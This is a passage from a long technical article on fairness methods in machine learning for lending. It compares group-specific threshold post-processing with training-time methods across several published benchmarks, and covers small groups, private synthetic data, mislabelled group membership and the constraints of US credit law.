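Sample size probably mattered too. The 2018 datasets had between about 8,000 and 60,000 people, compared with 600,000 to 2.3 million in the census tasks. With a larger sample, a learning algorithm has a better chance of approaching the Bayes-optimal score, and Hardt and colleagues proved that thresholds lose nothing when the score is Bayes-optimal. Cruz and Hardt did not rerun the comparison on the 2018 datasets, so their results do not show how much each difference contributed.

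### How far the result extends

All six datasets are tables with a moderate number of features, and none contain images or text. Boosted trees are very good at learning from tables like these, and Cruz and Hardt think the trees' scores were probably close to Bayes-optimal, though nobody can check this directly. They suggest that scores may be further from optimal on smaller datasets such as MEPS, and call for more research on when post-processing stops being the best choice.

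*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extended fairness adjustment to image and text models. The toolkit enforces fairness on validation data instead of training data, which protects against the overfitting described earlier. It optimizes accuracy at the same time, and can even improve a badly tuned ordinary model. This is another sign that comparison with a weak baseline can easily make a fairness method look better than it is.

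The study also omitted adversarial debiasing. It covered only methods that Cruz and Hardt could feasibly run, and few fairness methods have well-maintained public code. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, compared their own post-processing method with both reductions and adversarial training on Adult, COMPAS, the American Community Survey income task and 393,423 short biographies. The biography task was to identify each person's occupation from 28 possibilities using the language model BERT, with gender as the group. All the methods were group-blind, so the post-processing method had to estimate group membership from the other features.

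Training-time methods sometimes reached higher accuracy in these tests, a partial exception to the pattern Cruz and Hardt found. But they usually could not make the gap as small as post-processing could, especially when there were more than two possible outcomes. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing reductions and adversarial training. Post-processing solves a much smaller problem, and a standard solver can find its exact optimum.

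The training-time methods' higher accuracy may partly reflect their larger training sets. On Adult and COMPAS, Xian and Zhao trained the base model for post-processing on 35% of the records and used another 35% to adjust it, while the training-time methods learned from the full 70%. On the biographies, the base model was trained on 56% of the records and the training-time methods on 70%.

Other work supports the idea that a lender can handle prediction and fairness separately. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* splits training-time methods into two steps. The first trains a model only for performance, and the second uses only that model's predictions and the fairness constraint. The two-step version matched the original methods almost exactly. In *Where to Intervene?*, post-processing likewise gave the best trade-offs in tests on synthetic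 data.

Cruz and Hardt did not measure the effect of changing the approval rate, which matters to a lender that expects to do so. Xian and Zhao point out that their post-processed classifier stays fair only at the thresholds for which they fitted it, so the lender would have to repeat the adjustment after each change. It would not have to if adversarial training had made the score fair at every threshold.

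The recipe also requires knowing each applicant's group when making the decision. Cruz and Hardt compared every method with thresholds that use this information. If the law forbids a lender to use race in its decisions, the lender can't use those thresholds, and a training-time method that performed worse than them could still be the best legal option.

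## Benchmarks that find no single winner

Cruz and Hardt found one approach that matched or beat every other method they tried. Most other large comparisons conclude that the best method depends on the dataset, the settings or the fairness measure, but many of them never tested group-specific thresholds. *ABCFair* lists seven earlier comparisons, and only three, including Cruz and Hardt's, cover any post-processing methods. Friedler and colleagues' 2019 comparison, one of the first to use a wide range of fairness measures, included one pre-processing method and three in-processing methods.

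Four benchmarks since 2023 cover enough methods and data to test whether the rankings of methods are consistent. The Fair Fairness Benchmark, or *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), has by far the most runs. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the FFB methods under other settings in *Different Horses for Different Courses*. *ABCFair* varies how the problem is framed, and Simson and colleagues varied the data, using their FairGround collection.

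| Benchmark | Pre-, in- and post-processing methods | Data | Fairness measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0, 7, 0 | 14 sets of tables and images, plus online comments | Nine, but the ranking uses demographic parity | 45,079 runs |
| Ganesh and colleagues | 0, 7, 0 | 7 tables | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | 21 settings per method and dataset, with several random seeds |
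| *ABCFair* | 4, 5, 1 | 6 tables | Seven, including demographic parity and equal opportunity | 5 random seeds per setting |
| Simson and colleagues | 2, 4, 1 | 44 tables | Demographic parity, equalized odds | 5,440 models |

### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues wanted to remove the differences in data preparation that made published results hard to compare. The accuracies that earlier papers reported on Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points. The benchmark prepares every dataset in the same way and trains neural networks with seven in-processing methods:

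- Three methods add a penalty for the gap between groups in approval rates, in true positive rates, or in both error rates.
- Prejudice Remover and HSIC penalize statistical dependence between the prediction and the group. HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) compares pairs of people in each training batch. The penalty grows if people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group.
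- Adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, a related method that works on the network's internal representation, train against an adversary.

HSIC gave the best trade-off overall, although it did less well on images. For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably reduced the gap. Adversarial debiasing was the exception, with results too scattered to show a consistent trade-off.

This ranking measures fairness by demographic parity, so it has limited value for a lender that wants equalized odds. Liu and colleagues later tested HSIC on Adult with sex as the group. It reduced the gap in positive predictions from 16.5 to 2.7 percentage points but widened the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 to 18.5 points. Far more men than women in the data have high incomes, so a network that gives both sexes the same share of positive predictions has to favour high-earning women over high-earning men.

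Han and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on each dataset to see how much unfairness there was to remove. On the change-of-address task from the American Community Survey, the true positive rates differed by less than 0.2 points between sexes and between racial groups. On the German credit dataset, the gap between age groups averaged 8.3 points, but its standard deviation across ten runs was 6.1. They advised against testing fairness methods on either of these, on a bank marketing dataset, on a larger census income dataset, or on the survey's employment and health insurance tasks.

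They chose in-processing methods partly because they consider them more effective at reducing bias. Their benchmark can't test that belief because it includes only in-processing methods.

### Rankings under other settings

Ganesh and colleagues criticized that benchmark for using a single group of training settings, which might suit some methods better than others, and for pooling results across datasets, which could hide a method that did well on only some of them.

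Using the same code and seven methods, they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture on each dataset. The batch size is the number of examples the network processes before each update, and the learning rate controls how large the update is. For each combination, they tried three penalty weights and repeated the training with different random seeds. In their abstract, they also name feature selection as a choice that can change a ranking, but they did not vary it in their experiments.

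On Adult, HSIC did best under the original settings. Under other settings, Prejudice Remover and the approval-rate penalty did as well or better. With a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.1, most methods that had done well failed to converge, but the two adversarial methods, which had not stood out before, scored well on fairness.

HSIC also lost its lead on COMPAS and German credit. Both datasets are small, and their default batch size was 32. HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of people within a batch. A batch of 32 people has only 496 pairs, while Adult's default batch of 1,024 has more than 500,000.

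LAFTR, usually one of the weaker methods, was competitive on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that it benefited from the dataset having few input features. This doesn't fit the feature counts that Han and colleagues list for the same code, which after preparation are 405 for COMPAS and only 101 for Adult.

When Ganesh and colleagues compared only each method's best models across all settings, several methods performed similarly on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. Results for equalized odds and equal opportunity were similar to those for demographic parity. They therefore suggest choosing between methods by other criteria, such as running time and how arbitrary the decisions are.

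Arbitrariness can be measured as the share of people who receive different decisions from models of similar accuracy. On Adult, this share was 17% for ordinary training, 37% for the penalty on both error rates and 47% for adversarial debiasing. On COMPAS, it was 93% even without a fairness method, so a defendant's classification depended heavily on which of several similarly accurate models the court used.

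Their study shows that in-processing methods are hard to rank against each other. It included no post-processing methods, so it gives no evidence about thresholds. Han and colleagues also advised against using four of its seven datasets, and methods are likely to look alike on data where there is little unfairness to remove or where the measured amount is mostly noise.

### Scores or decisions

*ABCFair* includes thresholds, using Cruz and Hardt's software, and compares them with nine other methods on five American Community Survey tasks and a small dataset of school results. The benchmark trains neural networks and reports each method's best performance within a chosen limit on unfairness, so it can compare methods even when their fairness gaps differ.

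Thresholds can look very weak or very strong in these results. On the health insurance task, the unconstrained network had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 81.2%. With a limit on unequal opportunity, thresholds had an AUC between 69% and 70%, while one training-time penalty, from the fairret software library, stayed at 81.2% under every limit.

This drop has little to do with fairness. Thresholds turn scores into decisions, and the ROC curve of a yes-or-no decision has only one corner. The area under it is

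½ × (1 + TPR − FPR)

For group A in the running example, this is ½ × (1 + 0.8 − 0.2), or 0.8. The score behind those decisions normally has a larger area, because it also ranks applicants among the approved and among the refused. Thresholds lost about as much area even when the limit was loose enough for the unconstrained network to meet it, which confirms that the loss came from discarding the ranking.

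The result on decisions was quite different. In one test, the limit was on demographic parity and applied to each protected attribute separately. It capped the gap between any group's approval rate and the overall rate, as a proportion of the overall rate. The unconstrained network was 78.8% accurate.

| Largest permitted departure | Thresholds | Exponentiated gradient | Other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
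| 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |
| 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |
| 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% | Most reached about 78.9% |

A lender that makes automatic decisions should give more weight to the accuracy figures. Thresholds leave the score as unfair as it was, so a method that changes the score may be more useful if a loan officer reads it before deciding.

The school dataset covers 856 students and has two labels for each, the student's actual result and a person's guess at it. *ABCFair* treats the guesses as the more biased label and trains every model on them. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best ordinary trade-offs between accuracy and fairness did worse in the second test. The dataset is too small to support much on its own, but these results give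 some reason to doubt accuracy rankings wherever the recorded outcomes are biased.

### Forty-four datasets instead of three

Simson and colleagues tested whether the usual datasets are typical of a wider collection. Their 44 datasets have 118 to 3.2 million records and 4 to 1,941 features. Many record several protected attributes, such as sex and age, and using these separately or together gave 136 test cases. The researchers ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each case, with five random splits.

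The methods often changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01. When the effects were larger, the methods' ranking varied considerably from case to case. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but none was consistently best. Learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often improved fairness at a large loss of accuracy.

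The collection also shows that results on a few popular datasets are a poor guide to results on the rest. Simson and colleagues built a smaller benchmark by repeatedly adding the test case whose pattern of gains and losses was least correlated with the patterns already included. They could choose 22 cases before the average correlation rose to zero. Knowing which methods helped most on some of these cases would therefore give a researcher little basis for predicting the ranking on the others. The full collection is itself limited, covering only ten countries.

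To explain the differences, random forests were trained to predict each method's effect from properties of the data. How well the other features predict group membership mattered for every method, though less for adversarial debiasing. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

This benchmark compares thresholds with training-time methods on equalized odds, and thresholds are not among the three methods it singles out. But the test put thresholds at a disadvantage. Judging by the number of models, each method produced only one per test case and split, so no method had a range of settings to choose from or a curve of trade-offs. Thresholds were also applied to logistic regression, which fell far short of the best results in Cruz and Hardt's study. Learned fair representations did badly in that study because of their sharp losses of accuracy. Simson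 and colleagues call their experiments illustrative, not a definitive ranking.

### A regularizer that appears to beat thresholds

Liu and colleagues make a more direct claim for training-time methods. They add a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If p and q are the distributions of scores in the two groups, it is

−log [ (∫ p × q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²) ]

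This is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. In one experiment on the Adult dataset, with sex as the group, they compared the penalty with a post-processing method they attribute to Hardt and colleagues. The table gives averages in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
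| Ordinary network | 85.6 | 90.8 | 8.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.3 | 90.2 | 2.3 |
| Post-processing | 80.3 | 84.4 | 2.1 |

The two fairness methods have almost the same gap, but the penalty method is three points more accurate. The gap covers only true positive rates, so the comparison is about equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues do not state which base model they post-processed, whether they allowed any gap, or whether the post-processing used scores or yes-or-no decisions.

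A rough calculation suggests that neither fairness method was equivalent to setting the best thresholds on the ordinary network's scores. In the test data from the original adversarial debiasing study, high-earning women made up 3.6% of people. Raising their true positive rate by 8.4 points would give correct positive predictions to another 0.3% of people. Even if four out of five new positive predictions were wrong, the lower threshold would add 1.2 points of error and remove 0.3, leaving accuracy at about 84.7%, which is higher than either fairness method achieved.

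The area under the ROC curve supports the same conclusion. If the post-processed output consisted of decisions, an area of 84.4% and an accuracy of 80.3% would imply a true positive rate of about 0.92 and a false positive rate of about 0.24. Equal opportunity gives no reason to make so many positive predictions. The method seems more likely to have started from a weaker score or added unnecessary randomness.

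Liu and colleagues' results call for further caution because they list 15 values they tried for the strength of their own penalty but none for post-processing. They also report conflicting results for the penalty. Its bandwidth setting controls how finely it compares scores, and they say their main experiments use a bandwidth of about 10. In a separate test at that bandwidth, the gap in true positive rates was 5.6 points and the gap in positive predictions was 20.3, worse than the ordinary network's 16.5.

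Most of the rival penalties in Liu and colleagues' main results target demographic parity, so their large gaps in true positive rates aren't surprising. Liu and colleagues also tested penalties aimed at error rates on the survey's income task. The gap was 0.5 points with the equal opportunity penalty, 0.6 with the equalized odds penalty and 0.9 with their own Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty did much better than the other two on demographic parity, so it may be a good way to reduce several kinds of gap at once, but the comparison on Adult does not show that it beats well-chosen thresholds.

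### Images

Training-time methods have so far given discouraging results on images, even though they seem well suited to neural networks, which learn their own features and could learn fairer ones. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CelebA to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, with sex as the group. The ordinary network was 78.1% accurate and had a gap in true positive rates of 35.7 points. Each of five penalties reduced the gap to between 1.5 and 5.9 points but lowered accuracy to between 62% and 66%. Always giving the more common answer would be right about 51% of the time, so the penalties removed around half of the network's improvement over that baseline.

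In Chai and colleagues' experiments on the same task, group-specific thresholds lowered accuracy by only about two points. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Chai and colleagues started from a more accurate network with smaller gaps and aimed for equalized odds. The other study mostly used penalties to equalize the share of positive predictions. That share differed by 52 points between the sexes in the ordinary network, and closing a gap that large is bound to reduce accuracy substantially.

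If overall accuracy falls by 13 points, at least one sex must lose 13 points or more. Liu and colleagues do not give accuracy for men and women separately, so it is unclear whether both groups lost accuracy. This matters for the levelling-down objection, since a penalty that makes predictions worse for everyone is harder to defend than one that shifts mistakes from one group to another.

Han and colleagues also tested the detection of toxic online comments, using features from a language model. The trade-offs mostly resembled those on tabular and image data. Because the language model stayed fixed, the test doesn't show whether fairness training could improve what such a model learns from text.

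### Training with the constraint and then adjusting

In the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covered tasks with more than two possible outcomes, combining constrained training with thresholds generally gave results between those of the two methods used separately. The combination would be expected to beat either method alone if constrained training improves the score and thresholds make the best use of any score.

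They trained a network with their version of reductions until its violation of equalized odds fell to a chosen level, then switched to their post-processing method. They switched at 0.15 and 0.10 in two tests on the Brazilian exam data, and at 0.20 and 0.15 on the US income data. These figures are deviations from the overall rate, not gaps between groups.

The combination was slightly better in some cases, but the general pattern is what we would expect if constrained training mostly trades accuracy for fairness and does little to improve the score. If so, the lender would be making part of the same trade with each method.

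The experiment is narrow, though. Both methods are group-blind, and in theory both approach the same optimum, which leaves little to gain from combining them. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues compared in-processing methods only with each other and post-processing methods only with each other, so the study provides little other evidence on which type is better.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in base models explain part of the disagreement. Threshold methods were applied to logistic regression in Simson and colleagues' tests, neural networks in *ABCFair* and mostly boosted trees in Cruz and Hardt's study. The choice of base model can affect training-time methods just as much. Exponentiated gradient was one of the best fairness methods in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, but on the health insurance task in *ABCFair* it was more than six points less accurate than the ordinary network,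 even under loose fairness limits. That gap looks more like a training problem than accuracy lost to the fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing could separate the two explanations, but the other benchmarks don't use it.

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. In the running example, the true positive rates differ by 0.2 and the false positive rates by 0.1. *ABCFair* divides each group's rate by the overall rate, which is 0.7 for true positives and 0.25 for false positives. By that measure, the violation is 14% for true positives and 20% for false positives, so the disparity would appear larger among defaulters than among repayers.

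Tuning budgets matter because results vary by chance. Suppose a method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, and a researcher reports the best run. That run will be about 0.4 points above the method's average if there are three runs, and about 1.1 points above it if there are 50. A method that gets 50 runs will therefore appear about 0.7 points more accurate than an identical method that gets three, unless the researcher chooses the best run on one set of data and measures its accuracy on another. Han and colleagues split their data only into training and test sets, and Ganesh and colleagues reused their code to search for each method's best models. Lucky runs could explain some of the closeness between methods in the later study.

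How a study splits its data particularly affects thresholds. *ABCFair* passes the training data to its post-processing step, as Agarwal and colleagues did in 2018, while Cruz and Hardt chose thresholds on data the model had not seen. Small datasets add noise to every method's results. *ABCFair* and Simson and colleagues used five splits. If the gaps of two methods on German credit each varied independently by 6.1 points between splits, as the gap did for Han and colleagues' ordinary network, a benchmark would need nearly 150 splits for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

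## Threshold adjustment with small groups, synthetic data and mistaken group labels

Cruz and Hardt's evidence for threshold adjustment comes mostly from census datasets far larger than most lenders have. A lender may have data on only a few members of some groups, privacy rules may require it to train on synthetic records, and some of its group labels may be wrong.

### Eight evaluations of one tool

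Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for choosing group-specific thresholds, in eight evaluations from areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent data sources. In each evaluation, Narla adjusted a logistic regression, a gradient boosting model and sometimes a random forest, for a total of 21 combinations of model and evaluation.

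The headline result is about demographic parity. The gap in positive predictions fell in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 0.2, and rose in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Narla also ran the tool with equalized odds as the target. Sorting those results by their starting gap in the same way gives a somewhat better record:

| Starting gap | Demographic parity: fell / rose | Equalized odds: fell / rose |
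|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 9 / 5 | 12 / 2 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Below 0.05 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 |

The equalized-odds gap for gradient boosting on the law school data fell from 0.528 to 0.007. Both failures on large gaps involved random forests. On an additional credit card dataset, which is not in the table, the gap grew for all three models from starting values below 0.02.

Narla advises measuring the initial gap before adjusting a model, and being wary of adjusting one that is already nearly fair. The advice is sensible, but the evidence on nearly fair models is weak because the comparison mixes the effect of the fairness adjustment with the effect of a new accuracy target. The base models used the default threshold, whereas Narla set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of negatives the model gets right.

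On the agricultural loans, about 5% of borrowers defaulted, and the gradient boosting model originally predicted default for about 2%. A model that flags so few borrowers can't have a large gap in positive predictions between groups. After the adjustment for demographic parity, it flagged between 16% and 19% of each type of business, and the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Narla acknowledges that the comparison mixes the effects of the new objective and the fairness constraint. Separating them would require an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy, which the study did not include.

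### Why the five failures reversed

Four of the five failures on large demographic parity gaps came from COMPAS and the American Community Survey income task. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A single person's rate is either 0 or 1, which makes a large gap almost certain. After adjustment, the gaps for the three COMPAS models were 0.714, 0.714 and 0.571, or 5/7, 5/7 and 4/7, as one would expect from comparing seven people with one.

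Narla then left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed 8 of 1,235 people from COMPAS and 30 of 20,000 from the survey. The adjustment now narrowed the gap for all six models. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187; with all groups included, it had risen from 0.545 to 0.714. Leaving out the small groups also lowered the pre-adjustment equalized-odds gap for gradient boosting on COMPAS from 1.000 to 0.296. The measurement is steadier without the smallest groups, but it no longer shows how the model treats their members.

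The fifth failure, a random forest that predicted school performance, had a different cause. Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that trained the model, as Fairlearn's examples do. The forest classified all of those students correctly, so thresholds chosen on them did not suit new students.

When Narla set aside a quarter of the training data for choosing thresholds, the forest's gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363. A random forest on the medical survey data improved in the same way. Logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorize less, improved less with held-out thresholds than without them on both datasets. But holding data out leaves fewer records for training and few for choosing thresholds. The school dataset has only 395 students, so the result of 0.007 is partly due to luck.

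Narla ran each check on only two of the evaluations and reported the results for demographic parity. The problem with memorized data should be at least as bad for equalized odds, because a perfect fit hides any gap in error rates. Three of the six combinations in which the equalized-odds gap grew used random forests, compared with only five of all 21 combinations.

### How many people an error rate needs

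Equalized odds needs more data than demographic parity because each rate uses only the people with one outcome. If a group's true positive rate is p and the lender estimates it from n repayers, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8, the standard error of a group's rate is 0.08 for 25 repayers and 0.008 for 2,500. Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 0.05. Even if a group with 25 repayers had the same true rate as a much larger group, the measured gap would exceed 0.05 about 45% of the time. With 2,500 repayers this would almost never happen.

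The lender needs about 250 repayers to estimate a rate of 0.8 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Narla's minimum of 30 records per group is therefore too low for estimating error rates, since a group of 30 might include 15 repayers or fewer.

Comparing many groups adds to the problem, because the largest gap is between the groups whose measured rates happen to come out highest and lowest. If two groups have 25 repayers each and the same true positive rate of 0.8, the measured gap will average about 0.09. With six such groups, the number of racial groups in Narla's COMPAS data, the largest gap will average about 0.20.

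*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a real example from a small subgroup of COMPAS defendants. A fixed limit on the gap in positive predictions signalled a violation for this subgroup in roughly half of the random train-test splits. The paper proposes a statistical test that accounts for group size, and this test gave the same result for the subgroup in every split. In a large group, the test can also detect a real difference that falls within the fixed limit.

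Sampling error affects the thresholds as well as the audit. If the measured rate for 25 repayers happens to be 0.08 below the true rate, the lender will lower their group's threshold too far and may create a gap where there was none. This could be another reason nearly fair models sometimes got worse.

### Differentially private synthetic data

A lender that can't share customers' records may release artificial ones with similar statistics. These can still expose real people if the generator has memorized them. Differential privacy limits the risk by restricting how much any one record can affect the output. A generator M satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

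Pr(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) in S)

Changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 5% at ε = 0.05, but by a factor of up to about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is a very weak guarantee. Generators meet the condition by adding random noise, and the same amount of noise distorts a count of 50 people proportionally far more than a count of 5,000.

*Where to Intervene?* compares eight fairness interventions on such data, at 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20. Its main generator selects small tables of counts, adds noise to them, and draws artificial records from a distribution that fits the noisy tables. The experiments used Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and a simulated dataset, with 20 random seeds. They trained three kinds of model on synthetic records and tested them on real ones.

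Three of the interventions change the training data, and two are the reductions methods, exponentiated gradient and grid search. The other three are post-processing methods:

- Equalized-odds post-processing is the linear program of Hardt and colleagues for yes-or-no decisions.
- Reject-option classification changes only decisions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one.
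- Calibrated equalized odds settles for a looser match between error rates so that scores keep their meaning as probabilities.

Reject-option classification reduced disparities most consistently, with a moderate loss of accuracy. Equalized-odds post-processing did about as well on the real datasets but typically lost more accuracy on the simulated one. Calibrated equalized odds sometimes kept accuracy higher, but its effect on fairness varied with the dataset and the measure.

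The benchmark compared the stages by scoring each method on its distance from perfect accuracy and zero gap, weighted equally. The better of reject-option and equalized-odds post-processing beat the better training-time method in 79% of 11,088 comparisons, and beat the best method that changes the data in 73%. *Where to Intervene?* concludes that post-processing is the most reliable stage.

That conclusion does not fully cover equalized odds, because the benchmark's "EOD" is the difference in true positive rates, which measures equal opportunity, and no experiment measured the gap in false positive rates separately. The post-processing methods also had an advantage in the main experiments because they made their adjustments on real held-out records. When synthetic records replaced the real ones, reject-option and equalized-odds post-processing still gave the best trade-offs, though the change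 mattered more at budgets below 1. If a lender uses real records for the adjustment, the people in those records lose the privacy guarantee.

The training-time methods might have done better with more tuning. In a further test, 25 settings for each reductions method produced only slight changes, but the permitted fairness violation was the same in all of them. A stricter limit might have produced smaller gaps.

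### Mistaken group labels

Group labels are often wrong, especially if the lender infers race from names and addresses. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a lender that has some wrong labels when it designs the adjustment but knows each applicant's true group when it makes a decision. They considered the version of the method for yes-or-no decisions, and proved that it cannot widen either gap in error rates if two conditions hold:

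- Among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the model's decisions.
- For each outcome, the share of A recorded as B and the share of B recorded as A add up to at most 1, and neither share is 1 by itself.

They also proved an upper bound on the gap that remains. The new gap in true positive rates is at most the original gap multiplied by the sum of two shares: the share of repayers recorded as A who belong to B, and the share of repayers recorded as B who belong to A. The same bound holds for false positive rates, with defaulters in place of repayers.

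Suppose 10% of the labels in the running example are wrong, at random. The two groups' rates of wrong labels then sum to 0.2, so the adjustment reduces the gap in true positive rates from 0.2 to at most 0.04. Because the wrong labels mix the groups, the lender sees an initial gap of only 0.16 and corrects too little. In A, it keeps 75% of the model's approvals and approves 17% of its refusals, instead of the 70% and 20% it would have chosen with correct labels. The true gap ends at about 0.03, and the overall error is 0.338, slightly lower than the 0.35 it would have been with full equality. Awasthi and colleagues proved that random labeling mistakes never raise the error in balanced cases like this one.

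Small groups get much less protection. In the clean-record example, there are 450 repayers in A and 50 in B. If 10% of each have the wrong label, the repayers recorded in B are 45 people from A and 45 from B, so half of them are mislabeled. The sum is now 0.51, and the theorem guarantees only that the gap will be cut roughly in half.

If the second condition fails, the lender adjusts the wrong group. If 90% of the group labels in the running example were wrong, the lender would mistake A for the group with worse predictions and randomize B's decisions, and the gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.28. A lender would probably notice that many wrong labels.

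Failures of the first condition are harder to notice. In a counterexample from Awasthi and colleagues, the model approves 65% of repayers in one group, 60% in the other, and no defaulters. The data wrongly place 15% of the first group's refused repayers, about 5% of all its repayers, in the second group. This makes the first group's approval rate among repayers look like 69% and the second's like 57%. To close this apparent gap, the method keeps only 83% of approvals in the first group. That group's real rate falls to 54%, so the real gap grows from 5 to 6 percentage points and now favors the second group.

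Awasthi and colleagues also tested the method on survey data about drug use. A classifier predicted each person's sex from two personality traits and was wrong 40% of the time. With these labels, the gap in true positive rates for amphetamines fell from 0.085 to 0.076, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute this increase to the small sample, because the gap also grew with correct labels. In a separate test on the Adult dataset, they assigned wrong group labels only to people the model had misclassified, and the gaps grew sharply even at moderate levels of error.

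A lender that also relies on wrong labels when making decisions is worse off, because ordinary post-processing then guarantees nothing about the true groups, as Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) point out in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*. With 10% of labels wrong in the running example, error rates would be exactly equal across the recorded groups but would differ by about 0.06 between the true groups. If the lender knows how often labels are wrong, it can estimate the true rates and equalize those, and the paper gives a method for this.

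### Training with the same faulty data

Small groups cause similar trouble for training-time methods, which estimate the same error rates from the same people. The guarantee for reductions also loosens for small groups. Training-time methods can also do worse when the model memorizes its training data. Cotter and colleagues' remedy is to use separate data for the learner and the auditor, which they tested on a simulated task designed to be easy to memorize. It kept the model closer to its limit on new data, with a small loss of accuracy, and helped most with the largest networks. However, *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) reports that on the Adult dataset, splitting the data only marginally increased how often a demographic parity limit held on new data, and made the error rate more variable.

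Wrong group labels harm a group-blind model less, because it never applies one group's rule to someone from the other. Mozannar and colleagues proved that if labels are wrong at random, such a model has exactly equal error rates for the recorded groups only if it has them for the true groups. But few models reach exact equality, and otherwise the recorded gap is smaller than the true one. With 10% of labels wrong and groups of equal size, a recorded gap of 0.04 means a true gap of 0.05. Label noise also loosens their guarantee for reductions, multiplying the bound on the gap by 1.1 when 10% of labels are wrong and by 3 when 40% are.

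In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) show that a lender can compensate for wrong group labels during training by setting a stricter fairness tolerance, if it can estimate how often the labels are wrong. Without such a correction, a training-time method called FairBatch could not achieve a low demographic parity gap when 10% to 50% of the group labels were wrong, according to a preliminary experiment in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023).

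Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) got more encouraging results in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*. They compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while randomly changing between 10% and 90% of the sex labels. Exponentiated gradient and a method that reweights the data before training stayed accurate and close to equalized odds at every level of noise. Reject-option classification was unfair on every dataset at all noise levels, which conflicts with its success on synthetic data. Results for calibrated equalized odds varied. The study did not include the method of Hardt and colleagues.

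The measure in that study averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel. The success of exponentiated gradient may also have had little to do with the constraint. When half of the sex labels are changed at random, recorded sex carries no information about real sex, so a constraint based on it can't equalize error rates between the sexes. The model still stayed close to equal odds, and on these datasets it may have been enough that the model did not use sex as an input when making decisions.

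Methods designed for mistaken group labels did not clearly do better. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) proposed two ways to protect the true groups during training. When Ghosh and colleagues tested both, they had poor accuracy on all four datasets, regardless of the noise level.

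## A lender that may not use race in its decisions

A US lender that set a different threshold for each racial group would break the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and extended to race in 1976, forbids racial discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B, part of which it rewrote in 2026.

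### Using race and asking about it

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a creditor may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law otherwise permits or requires it. The rule makes no exception for lenders that want to equalize error rates. A lender with a separate threshold for each race must use the applicant's race, and two people with the same score can get different decisions because of it. The lottery in the running example also uses race, since only people in A have to enter it.

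The rules for age are looser. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over, and any system may use age in their favor. A lender could therefore lower its threshold for these applicants to raise their true positive rate. But equalized odds can also require a lender to refuse more people in one group to match the error rates of a group that its model predicts less well, and the lender could not do this to applicants aged 62 or over.

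Regulation B also bans lenders from asking about race, with a few exceptions (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Home lenders must collect applicants' ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders. From January 1, 2028, a separate CFPB rule will require lenders to small businesses to collect similar information. Other lenders, such as credit card issuers, can generally ask only as part of a self-test of their compliance. They must tell applicants that answering is optional, and they may not use the answers to judge creditworthiness.

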